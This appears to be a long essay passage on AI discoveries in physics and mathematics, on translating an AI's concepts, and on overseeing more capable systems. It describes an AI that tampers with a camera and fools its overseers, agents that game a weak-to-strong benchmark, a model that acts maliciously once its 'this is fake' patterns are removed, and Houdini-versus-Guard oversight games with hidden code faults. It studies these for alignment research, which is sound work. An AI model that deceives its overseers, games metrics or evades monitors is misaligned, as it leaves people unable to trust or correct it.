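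For comparison, Krenn and colleagues also optimised the settings of Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. More than 50 of Urania's designs still did better. The best design for studying what happens after neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager, so it could detect the same event about 4.1 times as far away and cover about 69 times the volume of space.

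So far, these gains exist only in simulation. When the simulation checked too few frequencies, Urania produced designs tuned only to those frequencies, a problem Krenn and colleagues fixed by checking 100. *Generative Optical Design*, a page by the research group Caltech Experimental Gravity, lists noise sources that the search still leaves out, such as vibration in the mirrors' suspensions, and says that adding them might change which designs are best.

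The physicist Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the early designs were "really not comprehensible by people". Even after simplifying the output, the team needed months to work out what one of the designs was doing. That design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector. This probably used a way of reducing noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. A design for detecting exploding stars made the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding little noise. It did so by extending a known effect in which the pressure of light acts on a mirror like a spring.

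Krenn and colleagues simplified and explained the neutron-star design, but their version was only half as sensitive as the original, so it would cover about an eighth as much space. They published detailed explanations of three designs. Anyone can check most of the others in a simulation without knowing why they work, and physicists might understand those too if they spent months on each.

The research group, Caltech Experimental Gravity, claims that the best designs contain "entirely new physics ideas", but Quanta Magazine reports that AI has not yet led to new discoveries in physics. The published explanations fit Quanta's report better, because they describe new combinations and extensions of known effects.

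A discovery can also lack an explanation even when it is a short formula. The physicist Kyle Cranmer and his collaborators used machine learning to predict the density of clumps of dark matter, the unseen material that makes up much of the universe's mass. The system produced a formula that fits the data better than a human-made one. Physicists can test the formula, but Cranmer says it lacks "the story about how you get there".

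### Mathematical results in 2026

Mathematicians can check a result more thoroughly than physicists can, because a proof does not depend on a simulation. They can also use Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. In 2026 AI systems began to produce major new results, some with proofs in Lean.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that certain points where a mathematical function equals zero, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on a single line. By 2020 mathematicians had proved that about 42% of them do. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this to more than 66%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts that an employee with no mathematical training gave the model the problem and left all the mathematical choices to it. The model generated more than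 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents.

Mathematicians then read and shortened the argument, reviewers looked for gaps, and Lean checked the proof. A later, independent proof reached the same figure by a different method. Experts therefore both checked and understood this result, although none had directed the work.

A second result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop a point at which some quantity becomes infinite and the equations break down. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The version most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem has no such force. About ten thousand agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17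 hours.

The agents wrote roughly 100 billion words, which would take a person about 760 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. The final report is only 166 pages long, but independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing it when Gusev and Bernal Neira published their paper later that month. The remaining work included confirming that the statement in Lean matched the mathematical claim.

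The origin of the ideas is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked with AI systems for about a year on closely related equations, extending earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says it investigated and ruled out any influence from the prompts he had given its coding tool. Either way, human experts were already pursuing a similar approach, which makes it less likely that the proof depends on ideas people could not have had.

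On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, and the claimed result is that none has a real part greater than 7/8. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed these claims, and the advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them.

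OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs. The others exist only in ordinary mathematical prose, and the company has said that these may contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a wrong sign invalidated the argument in one of them and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this is not a reliable error rate because reviewers had only just started.

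Some of the manuscripts may be correct but very hard to read. 24 Канал's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, a Russian-language report on an article in The Conversation, describes how a senior colleague of the article's author tried to read the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it as a journal reviewer. This is only one reader's experience, and a badly written manuscript can contain a proof that people would understand if someone rewrote it.

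Rewriting and reviewing both take time. If an expert needed two weeks for each manuscript, the whole release would take 28 years of work. Gusev and Bernal Neira had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They told groups of AI agents to make progress in several areas of optimisation theory and physical science, but gave them no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced more than the two researchers could review in several months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they do not claim that the rest is correct or new.

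Many results could therefore remain unexplained simply because nobody has time to study them. The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that the hard part of mathematics is shifting from finding arguments to checking them, explaining them and getting the community to accept them. In September more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that AI companies were harming mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark.

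### What a formal proof gives people

A proof that Lean accepts is very good evidence that its formal statement is true. As with the proof about Pythagorean triples, someone still has to check that the statement means what it should. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement is then easy to prove, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would accept the proof even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

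If the statement is right, people know that the theorem is true, even if nobody can follow the proof. This is much like knowing the result of a long calculation from a reliable computer. This knowledge rests on trust in software, but most mathematicians already trust theorems they have never checked, and human reviewers miss errors too. In the past, however, someone had usually understood the proof.

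Understanding a result lets people do more with it. A mathematician who knows why a theorem is true may see which assumptions it needs, or how to apply the same method to another problem. Krenn's team could generalise MELVIN's solution only after they understood it, and some of the grandmasters could apply AlphaZero's ideas to positions they had never seen. People who don't understand why a theorem is true can still use it in other proofs, but they may need the machine again for the next problem.

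A readable proof can also mislead people, because a mathematician might find the argument convincing and miss a wrong sign. A formal check can catch that mistake but does not make the proof clearer. People need both a readable proof and a formal check to be confident of a result and able to build on it.

Outside mathematics, a formal proof establishes only what follows from its assumptions. Lean could confirm that a detector design reduces noise in a mathematical model of light and mirrors, but not that the model includes every source of noise. Physicists would still have to build the detector, as the team in China did with the entanglement experiment.

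### Whether any discovery was inconceivable

None of these discoveries seems to have been inconceivable to humans. The grandmasters discussed AlphaZero's plans in ordinary chess language, the detector designs used known optical effects, and the mathematical results answered questions that people had asked. But this is weak evidence that AI systems will never make an inconceivable discovery, because researchers gave these systems tasks that people could state and looked for results that people could describe. If a system relied on a property that nobody could conceive of, researchers might notice only that its predictions were unusually good.

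Failing to explain a discovery for a while is weak evidence of a human limit, since physicists understood some of the strange designs after weeks or months. Comparing learners would be more informative. Suppose a second machine learned a chess concept from fifty examples and used it successfully in new positions, while the best human players studied the same examples for years, with every explanation and tool available, and never improved. The machine's success would show that the concept could be learned from those examples, so the players' failure would be evidence of a human limit.

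The limit might still be memory, if the concept combined more simple features than anyone could consider at once. To show that the concept was inconceivable, researchers would have to rule out every way of breaking it into parts that people could grasp, and nobody knows how to do that. Even if no player ever grasped the concept, people could still record it as the network's numbers, build it into another program and test whether that program won games.

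## Giving goals to a mind that uses different concepts

Suppose a town asks an AI system to keep its people healthy. The programmers give the system a simple model of the town as a list of residents, each either well or ill, and tell it to keep as many of them well as it can. After years of collecting data, the system replaces the list with a model of several million chemical and social processes, which predicts far better. Some of these processes run inside one body, some involve bacteria that pass between bodies, and others spread over whole streets. No part of the new model corresponds to a single person or to being well or ill. The system predicts next month's hospital admissions very accurately, but its goal refers to a list it no longer uses.

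An ontology is the set of objects and properties a mind uses to represent the world. The town's system has changed its ontology, and its instructions make sense only in the old one. The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals a machine could have, but this problem arises even if the machine starts with the goal its designers intended. It also does not depend on cognitive closure, because biologists might understand every process in the new model and still not know how to restate the goal.

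### Ontological crises

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc describes a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every state of the agent's model of the world. If the agent replaces the model, the function assigns no numbers to the new states, and the agent cannot plan until those states have numbers. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

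An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal refers only to its own inputs, as AIXI's does, because the inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the inputs are only a proxy for what designers want, just as recorded cures in the altered clinical trials were only a proxy for health.

He proposes instead to translate each new state into the old model and use the old numbers. The translation can be uncertain, so a new state may correspond to several old ones with different probabilities. If $U$ is the old utility function, the value of a new state $s$ is

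$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{r} \varphi(r \mid s)\, U(r)$$

where $r$ runs over the old states and $\varphi(r \mid s)$ is the probability that $s$ translates to $r$.

To choose $\varphi$, de Blanc introduces a second map, from the old model to the new one. With a good pair of maps, either model can be used to make the other's predictions. For example, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict there what some action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same observations. A program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

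In the town, suppose the old model gives each resident a value of 1 if well and 0 if ill, and a blood test is always positive for the ill and always negative for the well. The new model has three states, A, B and C. Matching the test results alone gives this translation:

| New state | Chance of a positive test | Translation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | Ill | 0 |
| B | 50% | Half ill, half well | 0.5 |
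| C | 0% | Well | 1 |

The system would therefore consider moving two residents from A to B as good as moving one from A to C. But the programmers had never considered B, and its value of 0.5 reflects how the test behaves rather than how healthy the residents are. Residents in B might be harmless carriers, whom doctors would call well, or might have a disease that comes and goes and eventually kills them.

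The method can also leave the goal completely undetermined. Suppose a disease has no symptoms and no test detects it. The old model has two states, well and ill, and a drug switches a patient from one to the other. The new model also has two states, P and Q, which the drug switches in the same way. De Blanc wants the translation to depend only on the models' structure, not on their labels, so translating P as "well" and Q as "ill" fits perfectly, but so does the reverse. A system whose goal is to keep everyone well would try to keep them in P under the first translation and in Q under the second.

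Such perfect symmetry is rare, but de Blanc found more than one candidate translation even in a very simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program started with random maps between the old and new positions, improved them in small steps, and settled on several different maps that no small step could improve. The best of ten runs matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle positions, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect. However, if the agent's goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the new middle position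 would have been worth 0.503, for reasons unrelated to what anyone wanted.

De Blanc offers the method as an ad hoc first attempt. It works only for models with a finite list of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when the list is long. Thirty yes-or-no facts about one resident give more than a billion possible states, so a map between two models of that size would have more than a billion billion entries.

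People have ontological crises too. Doctors used to consider a person dead once heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good. Then ventilators made it possible to keep a person's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and the old concept did not settle whether that person was dead. Doctors and lawmakers had to decide, and they would have had to even with a better mapping from the old biology to the new. Many countries now accept the permanent loss of brain function as death.

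### The guarded vault

A system may also start with concepts of its own, because modern AI systems learn their models from data. People then have to find out what the system knows without being able to read its model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system controls the building's locks, sensors and other devices. One part of the system, the predictor, takes images from a camera and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted video people like.

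Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. People would approve of the predicted video because the diamond looks safe. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow keep track of the tampering. This information is called latent knowledge because the predictor uses it but does not show it in its output.

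An obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The trainers use simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer perfectly in these cases. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person who watched the video would believe. The two reporters agree whenever the trainers are right, but if a theft fools everyone, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

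Mistakes by the trainers favour the simulator. If they mislabel 100 of 10,000 cases, training penalises the translator each time it disagrees with a wrong label, while the simulator copies the mistakes and gets a perfect score. In the same way, the town could train a reporter to say whether a resident is healthy, and end up with one that predicts what a doctor would conclude from the resident's file.

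Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would favour the translator. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the other trainers, and then label the video truthfully. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could invent. Such a reporter would fail only on tricks that use facts no person knows, such as an undiscovered effect in the camera's transistors, so no person could make training examples of them.

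Other AI systems could teach people those facts, but the teaching might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. People could also switch to whatever model of the world predicts the videos best, but in the worst case, that model contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond. They could then predict the video but not answer the question, as with the town's system and its millions of processes.

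Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. A simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a translator might need only a short dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones. For example, if the simulator takes a million lines of code, the translator might take only 10,000 when the predictor represents solid objects, but ten million when it represents only physical fields, and then the penalty would favour the simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A reporter could get that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose between stories that fit the video.

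These counterexamples show only that a training method could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it would fail, because they want something that works however capable AI systems become. They think an AI system is unlikely to represent the world in terms of a completely different physics. They worry much more about messy differences that people would not recognise as concepts. They also suggest that a system might make long-term predictions about society from principles that don't refer to individual people's beliefs. The town's system would be doing something similar if it predicted admissions from patterns across whole streets.

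### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a reason to expect less trouble. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world favours certain concepts, so many kinds of minds will learn them. As in Wolfram's example of the rock, a concept can leave out nearly every detail and still support predictions. Wentworth adds that most detail makes no difference at a distance, so any mind that predicts the world efficiently should use short summaries of what does. According to the hypothesis, these summaries are largely the concepts people already use. By this reasoning, the town's new model should contain something like the concept of a person, because the trillions of cells in a body move together, and anyone who knows where one is knows roughly where the rest are.

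Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one mind's concept must be expressible in another's. They consider two minds that make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each mind has a concept that explains everything the observations have in common. The first mind's concept, $\Lambda$, is a "natural latent" if

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

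The first condition means that once someone knows $\Lambda$, neither observation helps to predict the other. The second means that either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated portions have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it, and beyond that, one portion gives almost no information about the other.

If $\Lambda$ meets both conditions, the other mind's concept always determines it. Anything that one can work out from either observation alone is common to both, so a concept that explains everything they have in common must contain it. Conversely, a concept is sure to be translatable only if one can work it out from each observation alone, because the other mind could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its concept.

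The town could take two blood samples from the same resident. Either sample reveals the resident's blood group, so any model that fully explains why the samples are alike must contain the blood group in some form. A single sample often does not show whether someone is healthy, so the theorem does not guarantee that "healthy" can be translated, although a particular model might still contain it. Two thorough examinations a day apart would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, since they would usually agree and the theorem allows for small errors. In one example, Wentworth and Lorell flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Both batches usually have the same majority, and the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin.

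The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not how to find it or how hard it is to compute. An encrypted message can fully determine the original text even if no computer could recover that text in a lifetime. The theorem also assumes that the two minds make the same predictions. A more able system would often predict better than people, but the theorem can still apply where their predictions agree.

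One objection to the hypothesis is that even people, who have similar brains, do not always share concepts. Traditional navigators in the Pacific kept track of a voyage by imagining how a third island, neither their origin nor their destination, moved against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge for emergencies, although it was sometimes purely imaginary. The anthropologists eventually worked out the system, which suggests that such differences are not permanent barriers. *Natural Abstractions*, a review by Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that Wentworth's mathematics describes them correctly, and criticises the programme's progress and relevance to alignment. Few people work on the programme; Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates the equivalent of one to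 ten full-time researchers.

### Whether networks come to represent things alike

Researchers can also test whether existing networks share concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like different shadows of one world, so a network trained on either should learn about that world.

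A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and two networks may use completely different numbers for the same picture. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which pictures each network treats as similar. For every picture, they listed its nearest neighbours in each network and calculated the share that appeared on both lists. If three of ten neighbours appear on both, the score is 0.3. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

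Huh and colleagues then compared vision networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Two lists of ten items picked at random from a thousand would score 0.01 on average, so 0.16 can be far above chance even though most neighbours differ. They left open whether the remaining difference was noise or real disagreement.

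"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several reasons why neural networks might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for ten, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. But the paper predicts convergence only in systems that do many different tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures might use shortcuts that no other system shares. The paper also acknowledges that researchers often try to build human-like systems, which could make networks resemble people even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

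Later tests have made the finding less clear. Larger networks tend to have more layers, so comparing every pair of layers and reporting the best match gives them higher scores partly by chance. Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Larger networks were still more alike in which items they placed close together, but the trend largely disappeared on a measure that compares the whole arrangement. Similarly, two maps could place every town next to the right neighbours but show the country with different shapes.

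*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that these measures differ in more than scale. It finds that networks also converge on the links that connect the whole collection of items, but much less on exact distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the way the correction handles the best-matching layers could itself have removed the trend in the whole arrangement. They regard agreement about neighbours as a weak form of convergence and leave open whether the stronger form occurs.

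Some of the similarity comes from a shared general design rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. On a scale where 1 means that two representations have the same arrangement, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones scored 0.612, so training made the models less alike. The trained models were more alike in how they represented their inputs than in how they reasoned from them. Two systems might therefore represent a patient's file in much the same way and still reach different decisions about treatment.

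Even a perfect match would not show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies a problem from philosophy called the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern in the town's system is active for every healthy resident and for a few sick residents whose files look healthy. The pattern might represent health and be mistaken about those few, or it might represent a healthy-looking file and not be mistaken at all. Finding exactly the same pattern in a second network would not settle which of these it represents. The direct translator and the human simulator differ in the same way.

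### Reading concepts inside a language model

A different kind of evidence comes from looking for particular human concepts inside one network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that Anthropic's Claude models were ready to put into words. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer adjusts a long list of numbers. They measured how a small change to this list would affect what the model says at that point or later:

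$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is the rate at which the second list changes with the first, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and a thousand prompts. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. The result, called the Jacobian lens, turns the numbers at any layer into a ranked list of words.

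When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that were in neither the request nor the answer. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and after the researchers removed those patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before. This is the kind of latent knowledge Christiano and colleagues wanted to reach.

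The patterns also affect how the model reasons. Once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning.

These results are good evidence that the model uses some human concepts in its computation. They provide little evidence about concepts that people lack, because the lens can find only patterns that correspond to words, and in its basic form only to single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the model's features are not among these patterns. Many of those features handle routine tasks such as grammar, but the lens cannot show whether others are unfamiliar concepts. In the town's system, it might find "infection" but not a pattern across several streets that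 has no name.

### Concepts in a more able system

Most of these networks learned from human writing or from pictures that people took, and none was generally more capable than people. So their similarity to people is weak evidence about a system that learns mainly from its own experiments. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human games. Grandmasters could still grasp some of its more teachable ideas, but chess has simple rules that people wrote.

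Even if all capable minds converge on the same concepts, those may not be human ones. For many centuries European doctors thought health was a balance of four fluids: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. Modern doctors broadly agree with one another about infections and tumours, but they no longer explain illness by the four fluids. If a doctor from 1500 asked modern doctors to keep a patient's fluids in balance, they would have to guess what he wanted. More capable systems might likewise agree with one another but abandon today's concept of health.

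A superintelligence that deals with people would probably keep some version of their concepts, because it would need them to predict what people say and do. But the concept it uses to predict doctors may be "what doctors call healthy" rather than health itself. If its goal used that concept, the system could achieve the goal by fooling the doctors. Even if its goal used the right concept, it would meet residents in states like B, about whom people had never made up their minds. More information about what people already meant would not settle those cases, so the system would have to explain the choice in words people could follow and ask them to decide.

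## Predicting and checking a mind more able than its overseers

Before people rely on such an explanation, they need a way to predict what the system will do or to check what it has done. Both are harder when the system is more able than they are.

### Predicting results without predicting moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a character with greatly amplified intelligence. His editor's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer would have to be as intelligent as such a character to work out what it would do. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose AI alignment articles were mostly written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies the same point to Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Its programmers could not,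 but they knew it would look for winning positions and could expect it to beat most opponents. As a chess program improves, people become more confident that it will win, even though they are less able to predict its next move.

Suppose someone estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but RandomBlue will play much worse. If RandomBlue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the move is probably a blunder, but if Deep Blue makes it, the opponent should expect to do worse than before, because Deep Blue's search has probably found something the opponent missed.

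Greater ability does not guarantee a win, as noughts and crosses shows. A chess master who starts without a queen may even lose to a much weaker player. The result also depends on the rules and each side's resources.

Deep Blue's programmers also knew its aim because they had written it into the program. Developers who train a system on data cannot be sure of its aim, so they can predict only that it will probably achieve that aim, whatever it is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a hospital's system aims to make patients healthy and a 10% chance that it aims to get cures recorded. If the system achieves its aim half the time, there is a 45% chance that it will make patients healthy and a 5% chance that it will successfully falsify the records. If it always achieves its aim, those chances double to 90% and 10%, but the developers are no surer which aim it has.

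Uncertainty about the system's aim also makes surprises harder to interpret. If the hospital's system orders hundreds of freezers, the order could be part of an excellent treatment plan that no doctor has thought of, or of a plan for something else. Arbital suggests that people might infer a system's goal from what its past actions achieved. This fails if two goals have led to the same results so far. For example, improving health and increasing the number of recorded cures might lead to the same results until the system found a way to alter the records.

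People can predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing its goal. An example on Arbital describes people finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the machine was for. Instrumental convergence gives people a similar reason to expect many capable agents to try to keep running. They would then know what to guard against, but not how a particular agent would try to do it.

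### Whether containment is computable

If overseers cannot predict what a system will do, they might try to check its program before running it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; final version published in a journal in 2021) argues that no general check is possible.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case. A modern version of the argument starts by assuming that some program H can. Someone could then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would finish when given its own text. The second program then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When the second program is given its own text, H's output is wrong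 whether it is yes or no.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a program called Harm that can examine any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation from the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
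3. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and does not if T runs forever.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T finishes on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

A perfect containment system would block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. To tell them apart, it would need Harm, a procedure that cannot exist, so the system cannot exist either.

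The proof is valid, but it has little to do with superintelligence, because it applies just as well to word processors. It shows that no single checker is right about every program, but particular programs can still be checked. For example, a program that scores 20,000 viral shells one after another and then stops is easy to analyse. Engineers can also add a timer that stops any program after an hour, so they know it will finish.

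Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to finding the "busy beaver", the machine with a given number of internal states that writes the most symbols before it stops. No program can solve either problem in general. When they wrote, researchers had not settled the five-state case, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled it with a computer-checked proof, even though there is still no method that works for every machine.

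A checker could also be allowed to answer "don't know". If overseers refused to run any program that got this answer, they would reject many harmless programs but would not run a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that this would not help with a superintelligence, which could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. However, an operating system can also run any program, and engineers can still prove that it never lets one program overwrite another's files. Engineers might also prove that an AI system can send out only a list of 20,000 scores, whatever it computes.

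That proof would not show that the scores were harmless, since someone might use them to choose a shell for a deadly virus. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that covers such cases. Today's language models are also very hard to check, because their behaviour depends on billions of weights set by training, and nobody specified what each weight should do. These are serious practical obstacles, but the halting problem does not make them permanent.

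### Debate and weak-to-strong training

Researchers who cannot prove that a system is safe can still try to supervise it. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a more able system. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, argues that ordinary human evaluation is not enough because frequent evaluation costs too much and people struggle to judge work such as complicated computer code.

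One method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge decides between them. Suppose one system gives a thousand-step argument that a gene therapy is safe. The judge has no time to check every step, but the other system can point to the step it thinks is wrong, and the judge can check that one. The method works if exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. It could fail if the two systems cooperated to deceive the judge, or if one answer was easier to argue for whether or not it was true.

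In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels a set of examples and a stronger model learns from the labels. The weaker model stands in for people, and the stronger one for a system more able than they are. If the stronger model simply copied the labels, it would copy the mistakes too. Researchers hope that it already understands the task better than its supervisor, and needs the labels only to find out which task they mean. They measure success as the "performance gap recovered":

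$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the weaker model's accuracy, $s$ is the stronger model's accuracy after training on the weaker model's labels, and $c$ is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the stronger model has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to find a way for a model with half a billion weights to supervise a model with four billion in judging which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

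This success did not fully carry over to other tasks. When the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming, one worked on both but the other failed on programming. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gave no improvement distinguishable from noise. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics test, for example, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so it did not need the supervisor's labels.

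A small model's mistakes may also differ from those of human supervisors. If people consistently make the same mistake, a more able system could learn to copy it, as the human simulator does in the guarded vault example.

### How oversight changes with the ability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability. They had language models play games in which one side, the "Houdini", tries to defeat oversight and the other, the "Guard", tries to prevent this. They gave the players Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

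$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

If the ratings are equal, the power of ten is 1 and the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the power of ten is 10, so the Guard's chance is 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 points, the Guard's chance is 1/101, or about 1%.

These ratings apply to one game at a time. Engels and colleagues also gave each model a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They proposed that a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is able enough to play, then rises steadily with general ability, and levels off once the model plays as well as possible. To test this, they used a game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then brings the count to 6, 11 and 16 always wins. Once a model had found this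 strategy, more general ability did not improve its rating in the game.

They then studied four games that resemble oversight more closely. General ability did not always help the Houdinis more than the Guards. In Debate, it made judges better but did not help debaters win against the judge. In Backdoor Code, it helped the Houdinis more, mainly because more able Houdinis were more likely to write a hidden fault that worked, though their working faults were no harder to spot.

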